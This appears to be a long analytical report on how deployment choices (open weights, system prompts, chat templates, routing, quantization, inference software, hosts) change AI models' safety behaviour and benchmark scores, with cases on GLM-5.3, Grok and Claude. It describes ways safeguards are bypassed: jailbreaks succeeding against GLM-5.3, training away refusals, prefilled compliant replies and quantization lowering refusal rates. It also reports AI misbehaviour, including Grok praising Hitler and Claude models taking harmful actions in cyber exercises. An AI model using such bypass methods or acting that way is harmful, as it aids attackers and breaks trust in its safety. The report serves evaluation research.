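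The unfinished benchmark also leaves the capability comparison incomplete. The Next Web puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Without a complete cyber score for Opus 4.7, the cyber part of that estimate must rely on GPT-5.5 or on other results. CAISI avoided this problem in its own capability tests of GLM-5.2's rivals by using closed models without their system-level safeguards.

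MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, launched AILuminate in December 2024 to grade how often chatbots give hazardous answers. It listed "bare models" separately from "AI systems" so that readers would not accidentally compare a model alone with a complete service. Readers can't tell from these lists how much a filter contributes unless the same weights appear in both. Even then, a filter could halve a model's rate of hazardous answers without changing its grade, because the middle grade at launch covered rates from half to one and a half times that of a reference system.

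### GLM-5.3 as a service and as a download

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2. On its download page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training and says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

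Z.ai described request screening, monitoring and refusal training as protections against misuse. It also restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. It offered the model as a hosted service first and held back the weights for two weeks to complete safety tests and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the AI governance organisation Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

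The GLM-5.3 weights came out on the evening of August 28, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report from August 29. Sources differ on the date, possibly because Z.ai had just published a model with a similar name, GLM-5.3-Flash, which TechNode covered on August 27 in *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

Only some of the protections could go with the files:

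| Protection | Where it operates | After the download |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse malicious requests | In the weights | Included, but users can train it away |
| Screening of requests | On Z.ai's servers | Not included |
| Monitoring for misuse | On Z.ai's servers | Not included |
| Access limited to vetted partners | In Z.ai's accounts | No longer effective |
| Security review for some hosts | In the licence | Applies to very large companies |

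The licence provides only narrow legal protection. 凤凰网 reports that an organisation needs a security review only if it has annual revenue above $10 billion and wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This would cover the largest cloud companies, but not small hosting companies or anyone who runs the model privately, as an attacker probably would. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* instead describes the terms as the MIT licence, which has no such condition. It also contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

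Anthropic has never released the weights of Mythos, which Baptista and Chen describe as Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, so it can keep vetting the model's users. Z.ai could separate trusted customers from the public this way for two weeks. It acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were out.

If Z.ai trained the model to refuse more requests during the two-week delay, the weights it published on August 28 differ from those it served on August 14. A test of the service in mid-August and a test of the download in September could then give different results because of the weights as well as the filters.

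### What the assessments of GLM-5.3 measured

CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The model scored about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with the roughly 8.7 Z.ai had reported, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, which raises scores. These figures measure what the model can do when it attempts a task. They don't measure how often it would refuse a criminal's request or how well a host's filter would work.

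In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported on September 29 that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against "safeguarded Claude models". The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too.

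Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly for caution about open models. Its commercial interest in the result is a reason to look closely at what it compared. "Safeguarded" most naturally means Claude as a full service, with its classifiers running, while anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it without a filter. If Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 that way, the gap reflects both training and filters, as in CAISI's safeguard comparison for GLM-5.2, and separating the two effects would require running the same attacks on Claude with its classifiers off. The comparison is still fair for judging which model is easier to misuse, since an attacker can get GLM-5.3 without a filter but can't normally get Claude without one.

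The absence of successful attacks on Claude is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. When none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 100 failures would still be compatible with a rate of 3%. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

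Evidence from outside Anthropic supports its view of GLM-5.3's refusals. Irregular, a security firm, tested the officially released weights on 13 simulated attacks that required several dependent steps. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Because Irregular used the released weights, its test did not cover the screening on Z.ai's service. The result fits Anthropic's finding if GLM-5.3 refuses some openly malicious requests but readily helps with work presented as a technical task.

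Weak refusals have not necessarily led to serious harm. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued on October 6 that the public record didn't support the alarm. Blanco (2026) recounts in *GLM-5.3* that more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of disasters, but a month is a short time, and when an attacker runs a model privately, no hosting company has logs from which to identify the model.

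### Testing the worst case before releasing weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can estimate misuse risk from the complete service, including the trained refusals and filters, but one that publishes its weights can't count on either safeguard. CAISI warned in its GLM-5.2 report that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. With *a* and *m* both close to 1, the developer still has to estimate, before release, how much harm the weights could help someone do.

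Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. It then tested these copies instead of the cautious version that the public would download. Even the altered copies stayed below the level that OpenAI's safety policy classifies as "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, other open models came close to the altered copies without any special training. OpenAI therefore judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what an attacker could already get.

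The argument assumes that the attacker is no better at training than OpenAI. That was reasonable in August 2025, but this kind of result gets weaker with time. Better training methods, new tools and more computing power can make the same model files more capable, and the developer can no longer change those files.

The closest equivalent in 2026 is the test of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI ran before its weights were public. The institutes didn't remove the model's refusals, but the refusals probably didn't lower its scores much, since Kimi K3 attempted offensive operations anyway. Z.ai also tested GLM-5.3 for two weeks before its weights were public. Neither eWeek nor 凤凰网 describes a test with the refusals removed, which is the test that matters most for a model that people can download.

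Removing refusals is also not enough to find the worst case, as Japan's AI Safety Institute discovered when it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. In its first run, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings in the program that ran the model, all related to how the program requested the model's reasoning and passed it from one step to the next. The average rose to 8.34, and GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage of attack in eight tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2.

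The weights were the same in both runs. A developer that stopped after the first one might have concluded that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless and released it. Because the institute changed all three settings together, it couldn't tell which mattered most. It cautions that people who download a model can vary the tools and information they give it, so a low score under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

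A test can also exaggerate what a model can do. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities that testers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training, according to Pogorelec. Finding a planted flaw by comparing a program with a memorized original is much easier than finding an unknown flaw in unfamiliar code. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memorized code is in the weights. A developer preparing a release therefore needs some test material that can't have been in the model's training data.

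Worst-case tests are useful to closed developers too, because their models don't always run behind the public service's filters. After incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic noted that the safeguards on its production models, including cyber classifiers, would have added a layer of defence that the exercises lacked. The main safeguard against the model following an instruction to attack was its training.

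Assessors have to compare the result of a worst-case test with what attackers can already use. OpenAI could point to other open models that were nearly as capable as its altered gpt-oss. Z.ai would have had a harder time making that argument for GLM-5.3, which more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploit benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a combined index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI. Closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier, but most people could use them only through a service with filters and accounts.

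## Prompts, routing, precision and inference software

Japan's AI Safety Institute got a much higher score from GLM-5.3 by changing only three settings in the program around it. Every host makes many such choices, most of which users can't see, and any of them can make two copies of the same model behave differently.

### System prompts and the Grok incidents

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, as quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). It also said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's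 xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it described as "independent of the underlying language model". The update inserted outdated instructions into the text that Grok read. It went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed active for 16 hours.

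xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which part matters. They pointed to three lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

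The ablations changed the host but kept the weights fixed, which is half of the test for separating the two. The outburst occurred with the old lines, R(*w*, *h*) = 1, but not without them, R(*w*, *h′*) = 0, so the lines were necessary for it. xAI's statement describes no run of the same lines on a different model, R(*w′*, *h*), so its claim of independence from the language model goes further than the evidence.

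Another model would probably have obeyed the May prompt, at least in part. According to xAI, the prompt ordered a particular response, and developers train chat models to follow the host's instructions. The July lines are much milder. None of them mentions Hitler or Jews, and a company could easily ask a customer-service bot to be frank, human and engaging. A model with firmer trained refusals would probably have become ruder without praising Hitler. If so, the July incident was a combination risk, in which the prompt drew out a tendency already in the weights.

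Outside commentators tended to agree. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's training likely played a role alongside its instructions. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to the unfiltered online text that such models learn from. Musk's remark that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" also fits a weakness in the model. These are opinions, but researchers could easily settle the matter by giving several models the three lines and the same threads and counting the results.

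Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. That instruction isn't among the three that xAI blamed, so a full test would have to vary it as well.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting text to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later included one on which the line lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The same drop on both models makes the line the likelier cause, although comparing two models from one developer is a fairly weak test. Anthropic removed the line after four days.

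Prompts can also raise scores. CAISI measured mathematics scores 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that asks only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three sets of contest problems. If its scores had been even 5% lower and the other models' scores had stayed the same, it would have ranked behind every other model in CAISI's table on all three sets. CAISI doesn't explain the effect, but a fixed answer format may make it easier for the grader to find the answer, in which case the lower scores would have had little to do with mathematics.

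### How a wrong chat template changes behaviour

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source inference program, shows how much template errors can reduce successful tool calls. The engineer used a test that Moonshot AI published for checking hosts. It consists of 4,000 requests, many of which should lead the model to call a tool. Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 successful tool calls, while the downloaded weights on vLLM produced 218.

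The biggest fault was that vLLM's prompts to Kimi K2 lacked the final markers, which open the assistant's turn and cue the model to reply. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template's code explicitly declares. Kimi's code used a catch-all parameter to accept the setting that adds these markers, so vLLM dropped the setting without an error message. The prompt ended right after the user's words, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.

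The engineer found this by building the string separately and sending it to a lower-level interface that applies no template. The weights and the machine were the same, but most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in the formatting.

Two smaller faults remained. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it from a string into a list, and the template printed the list's brackets and quotation marks into the conversation. The model also sometimes copied a nonstandard tool-call label from earlier in the conversation, which made vLLM's parser fail and discard the whole call. Moonshot's API avoids this by rewriting such labels before the model sees them.

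After the repairs, about a thousand calls succeeded on vLLM (the post gives both 1,007 and 971). More than 300 others still failed, partly because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts which tokens the model can produce, and vLLM had no equivalent. So Kimi K2's reputation for reliable tool use was partly due to software on Moonshot's servers, which people who downloaded the model didn't get.

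The post counts tool calls, not refusals, but the same fault could affect refusals too. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applies each model's own template to safety prompts but not to multiple-choice questions, because developers train models to refuse in the assistant's turn. Without the marker for that turn, a model may extend a harmful request as if it were still the user's text. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier research that found refusal concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, so a formatting error that changes those tokens could change the rest of the answer. Every fault in the Kimi case was an accident, but someone can also tamper with a template on purpose.

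### Requests that a different model answers

A service may send some requests to a cheaper model, to a backup when the first model is overloaded, or to a safer model when a filter flags the request. Anthropic's apps openly pass flagged Fable requests to Opus models, so a test recorded as "Fable 5" can contain answers from two or three models.

Suppose a service reroutes a share *f* of the test questions. Let *S*_A be the named model's score on the questions it did answer and *S*_B the fallback's score on the rest. The tester records

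*S* = (1 − *f*) × *S*_A + *f* × *S*_B

In a hypothetical biology test of 200 questions, the service reroutes 60 questions from the named model to a fallback model. The named model gets 126 of its 140 questions right (90%), and the fallback gets 30 of its 60 right (50%). The tester reports the combined score of 156 out of 200 (78%), which is not the score of either model.

Knowing only the rerouted share doesn't narrow *S*_A much. The fallback could have got anything from none to all of its questions right, so *S*_A lies between (*S* − *f*)/(1 − *f*) and *S*/(1 − *f*). With *S* = 78% and *f* = 30%, that range runs from 69% to the maximum of 100%. A tester who logged which model answered each question can calculate the 90% directly.

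Even the 90% figure can mislead, because the filter picked out the 60 most sensitive questions, which are the ones that matter most in a biosecurity test. The named model never answered them, so the accurate entry for those questions is "not measured". A test of refusals could be wrong in either direction, because the fallback might decline a request that the named model would have answered, or answer one that the named model would have declined. Either response would be attributed to the named model.

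Some services forward prompts to other companies' servers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 28 such aggregators and routers among 200 systems for running language models. Unless the tester fixes the host, one batch of questions for a single model may go to several hosts, each with its own template and precision. A host could also deliberately serve a cheaper model under the same name, and detecting that from outside requires statistical methods.

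### What rounding does to a weight

Model developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. A 4-bit copy has only 16 possible values for each weight. A common method divides the weights into small groups, spaces the 16 values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest value. For example, if the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the spacing is 0.75/15 = 0.05. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the spacing is 17 times finer.

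| Original weight | 4-bit value | Error | 8-bit value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.300 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.3000 | 0 |
| −0.112 | −0.10 | +0.012 | −0.1118 | +0.0002 |
| 0.018 | 0.00 | −0.018 | 0.0176 | −0.0004 |
| 0.236 | 0.25 | +0.014 | 0.2353 | −0.0007 |
| 0.450 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.4500 | 0 |

A network multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. If all five inputs are 1, the original weights give 0.292 and the 4-bit weights give 0.300, because the errors in the 4-bit weights largely cancel. If the third input is −1 instead, the original weights give 0.256 and the 4-bit weights still give 0.300, because the errors now all raise the result. The change in the output depends on the size of the errors and on whether the inputs make them cancel or add up.

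One large weight also makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the last weight were 3.0 instead of 0.45, the spacing would grow to 0.22, and 0.018 would be rounded to −0.08. Small groups limit this effect but take more memory, since each group stores its own starting point and spacing. In the format Kaya mainly tested, with groups of 64, this raises storage from 4 bits per weight to 4.5. Other methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to decide how to round.

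### Measured effects on refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models in up to nine formats each, for a total of 51 combinations. In nine combinations, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the measured quality of ordinary answers stayed within two points of the original or improved. Seven of these nine were among the 11 builds made with the quantization methods AWQ or GPTQ. The worst was Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by more than 8. A company that checked only quality before deployment would have approved this build.

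Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that reducing precision to 4 bits could raise or lower compliance with harmful requests. In one test, he supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and checked whether the model continued with harmful content. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B did so for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts, with no part of the reply supplied. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

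The 4-bit version of Llama also refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks 5.7 points more often, so the shift isn't an improvement in safety.

Kaya's best experiment tested whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. He shuffled the rounding errors within each group and added them back to the original weights. He also replaced them with random noise of equal size. Across six such versions, the average change in compliance was close to zero in both models, +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Reversing the sign of the real errors moved compliance the opposite way, though neither reversal was significant by itself, and doubling the errors strengthened the shift. The pattern of errors mattered, much as in the five-weight example. Adding half of the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but hardly changed the probability it gave to ordinary text.

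Differences between quantized builds help explain why audits disagree. For Llama-3.2-3B under GPTQ, Kadadekar found 21 points less refusal, while Kaya's own GPTQ build was 5 points *less* compliant with jailbreaks. The two used different prompts, but they also made different builds, and each build has its own errors. Their results are closer for Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for personal computers. It did not shift the results for either of the two models Kaya tested, and no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points in Kadadekar's matrix, although one of the six builds still failed his wider safety checks. An assessor who knows only that a model is quantized to 4 bits therefore knows little about how that affects refusals, and also needs to know the format, and preferably the exact file.

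Eight-bit versions seem to change safety results much less. None of Kaya's showed a significant shift after correction for multiple tests, and the largest change among Kadadekar's was 2.6 points. CAISI's use of an 8-bit GLM-5.2 therefore probably did not distort its safeguard results much, though both studies tested far smaller models.

A host can also save memory while leaving the weights alone. As a model reads a conversation, it keeps intermediate values for every token in the KV cache, and the host can store these at lower precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how often models refused 320 harmful requests from a public benchmark, HarmBench:

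| Model | Original cache | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

Running these models at 8-bit or 4-bit precision changes the rates by at most about two percentage points. At 3 bits, DeepSeek refuses far less often and Llama refuses more often. At 2 bits, all of the models break down.

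The overall rates stayed steady, but many individual results changed. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 20.2% of the requests it had originally refused, or about 23 of 114. Its total refusals fell by only seven, so it must have started refusing about 16 others. Kaya saw the same with 8-bit weights, which changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts but not the overall rate. A single request that is refused on one host and answered on another is therefore poor evidence that the hosts differ in safety. The tester needs to compare rates across many prompts.

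The measuring instrument can also create an effect. Many studies detect refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't help". Let π be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the detector finds and *c* the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is

*m* = *s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)

Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests both before and after quantization, and the detector never raises a false alarm. If quantization changes the model's wording so that *s*, the share of refusals the detector catches, falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the measured refusal rate drops from 76% to 68%. The study would report an 8-point loss of safety even though the model refuses as often as before.

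Abbas and colleagues checked for this in eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. Their first keyword detector found only a third of the refusals that human annotators had marked. It missed some because one family of models writes "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and others because the refusal came after a long preamble. The researchers had deliberately included such cases in the sample, and the detector found 60% of refusals outside them. A corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4-bit precision. After calibration against the human labels, the rise in harmful compliance was about 2.6 points. The annotators agreed only moderately, so the true figure is uncertain, but it is clearly smaller than 4.7 points.

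Scoring rules matter just as much for other benchmarks. On a test of spotting made-up answers, 4-bit quantization raised SmolLM2-1.7B's score by 9.8 points under one way of scoring multiple-choice questions and lowered it by 13.6 under another.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that the models had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of secretly saving money. In its postmortem, Anthropic attributed the problem to three separate infrastructure bugs and denied ever lowering quality because of demand. According to this account, the weights stayed the same throughout.

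One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes it as an error in routing by context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. It affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31, but a much smaller share for most of the month. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the bug from August 5 to September 4 and describes the affected share as "a small percentage" of requests, with the impact growing from August 29.

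Another came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI processors. It caused errors during token generation, which put odd characters or broken code in the answers. It affected requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and requests to Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The last bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Before sampling, the service picks out the *k* tokens with the highest scores, and it used an approximate method to save time. On TPUs, the compiled version of this step could pick the wrong tokens, so the service could give a poor answer even when the model had computed good scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the symptom as lower-quality responses being selected too often. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

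Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, so a user's experience depended on which hardware handled each request. This made the complaints hard to interpret. The incident log listed two resolved bugs on September 9, and the postmortem published on September 17 listed three.

Ordinary evaluations could miss this because a bug that affects only some requests may change the overall score very little. If a bug affects 16% of requests and lowers accuracy on those by 10 points (an invented figure), the overall score falls by 1.6 points. That is less than the standard error of 2.0 in CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond, and for most of August the share of affected requests was far smaller. Users noticed anyway because they could see faults in individual responses, such as random characters in their code. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations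 and more quality checks on its live systems.

Anthropic had another such episode in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code and two related products. Besides adding the length limit, it had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, because long pauses made the program look frozen. This was a deliberate trade-off, as internal tests had shown that medium effort slightly reduced intelligence. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after complaints.

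The other change, on March 26, introduced a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save computing costs, but it did so again on every later turn. The model kept working but gradually lost track of why it had done things, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find the cause.

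None of the three changes affected the API, so a researcher who benchmarked Opus 4.6 through it that month would have found the model working normally, even though a programmer's complaints about Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would have been justified.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A shared service often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up.

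A host runs several requests together in a batch to use the processor efficiently. The number of requests in the batch can change how the software splits up long sums, which can change the last digits of each token's score. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. The rest of the answer may then differ too, because each token depends on the ones before it. For a request near the border between complying and refusing, the batch size can therefore determine whether the model complies.

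Some forms of quantization make a model's answers depend more on how inputs are batched. LLM.int8(), a widely used 8-bit method, rounds the intermediate values as well as the weights. Abbas and colleagues found that the number of answers changed by rearranging the items in a batch was 57% to 119% of the number changed by the quantization itself. Rounding the intermediate values to 8 bits was enough to cause this, presumably because a tiny difference can change which number a value is rounded to. A 4-bit method called NF4, which leaves those values at higher precision, gave the same answers in any batch.

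The variation goes away when everything stays fixed. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the same weights on the same setup for two of the models, and every one matched token for token. Customers of a hosted service can't keep everything fixed, because their requests are processed in batches with other customers' requests. The practical substitute is to run each prompt several times and report a rate.

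Changing the inference program affects results more than batching does. Pape and colleagues ran identical 16-bit weights on five inference programs and on Hugging Face's reference software. They used one type of processor, sent one request at a time, set the temperature to zero and applied the chat template beforehand. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for personal computers. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, the same model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 points across programs.

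Ollama accounts for most of the 16.6-point gap, and without it the spread is about five points. On a science test, its answers for this model were also over 9,000 tokens shorter than the reference on average, which suggests an unsuitable default setting more than rounding differences. Qwen3 4B's score on GSM8K varied by only 0.4 points. The software often makes very little difference, but a tester can't know in advance when it will make a large one. The researchers also surveyed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that few name the inference software.

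### One model on many hosts

Outside the laboratory, all these causes act together. Epoch AI ran Z.ai's GLM-4.6 through 15 API providers on GPQA-Diamond, and The Decoder reports that accuracy ranged from around 80% on Together and Fireworks to below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. Random guessing on that test gives 25%. Storing the weights in 8 bits would be unlikely to halve the score by itself, so the worst providers probably made a more basic mistake, such as using a bad template or a limit that cut answers short. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* treats model access and benchmark setup as separate sources of error.

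Moonshot AI has done the most to check the services that host its models. After it released Kimi K2 Thinking, users kept reporting strange benchmark scores, and the company traced many of them to incorrect sampling settings. It then enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own API. This top-p setting restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. But Moonshot still saw a large difference between its API and a third party's on one benchmark, and further testing showed that such differences were widespread.

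Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks for anyone who hosts Kimi. The first confirms that the service enforces the sampling settings. Others test image handling, tool calls and programming. Another uses the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, because its long answers expose cache bugs and losses of precision that short tests miss. Moonshot's own API scores 98.4% on the contest, which gives other hosts a target. The full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers.

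Moonshot itself sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in showing that rivals serve the model badly. Most of the checks are open source, so a rival can dispute the result. None of the six checks measures refusals, which is a bigger limitation for a safety assessor. A host could pass them all and still run a version that refuses less, as some of Kadadekar's builds did.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b. Their speeds ranged from 248 to 2,988 tokens a second. Their accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, although the caption of the table with these results gives the gap as 12.5 points and attributes it to low-precision "Turbo" versions. Both figures need caution because AIME has only 30 problems, so accuracy measured from one attempt at each problem has a standard error of about nine points, and with 19 endpoints, some will score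 poorly by chance. The comparison is informative only if each endpoint attempted the problems many times.

*AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, a summary by the blogger ndurner, relays a smaller but more specific difference, with Amazon's Bedrock service scoring 6.3 points below the leading host of gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond. Bedrock has since improved. In ndurner's own security tests of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, some results differed by 10 points or more between a home graphics card running Hugging Face's software and a data-centre processor running vLLM. Either the hardware or the software could be responsible, since both changed. These tests and the JailbreakBench result are among the few that compare security or safety behaviour, while most comparisons of hosts measure only skill.

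Hosts of the same model can differ for harmless reasons. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged from the local copy more than the other two did. According to the paper, heavy quantization could cause this, but so could a harmless difference in the chat template. It also isn't enough for hosts to publish their precision. The programmer Willison observes that even someone who knows a host's quantization may be unable to predict how well the model will perform there.

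Poor hosting can also distort comparisons between open and closed models. Evaluators with private test questions often avoid Chinese developers' APIs and use third-party hosts that promise not to keep the data. If those hosts run an open model badly, it looks further behind closed models than it is. *How far behind are open models* raises this possibility about its own estimates. The stakes are higher in safety evaluations, where a poorly configured host can make a dangerous model look incapable.

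## Data retention, jurisdiction and the power to withdraw a model

A host can run a model's weights correctly and still create risks that benchmarks don't detect. It may keep its customers' prompts, a government may force it to hand them over, and it can change or stop the service suddenly. To assess these risks, an evaluator has to read contracts, laws and court orders as well as the model's answers.

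### What DeepSeek keeps, and where

*Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek*, issued by the Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB in July 2025, concludes that DeepSeek's mobile app almost certainly collects everything users type, along with data about them and their devices, and stores it on servers in China. DeepSeek doesn't specify how long it keeps the data or whether it deletes it. According to the agency, data also goes to servers of Huawei and China Mobile, and there is evidence that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, received some. DeepSeek's December 2024 privacy policy listed users' keystroke rhythms among the data it collected, but the company removed them from the February 2025 version. Some of these findings come from the agency's internal analysis or unnamed partners, so outsiders can't check them all.

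The retention period determines how much data there is to steal or demand. A service that receives *n* conversations a day and deletes each one after *T* days holds *nT* of them at any time. An office that sends 1,000 a day would have 30,000 stored on a server that deletes them after 30 days, but 365,000 after a year on a server that never deletes them.

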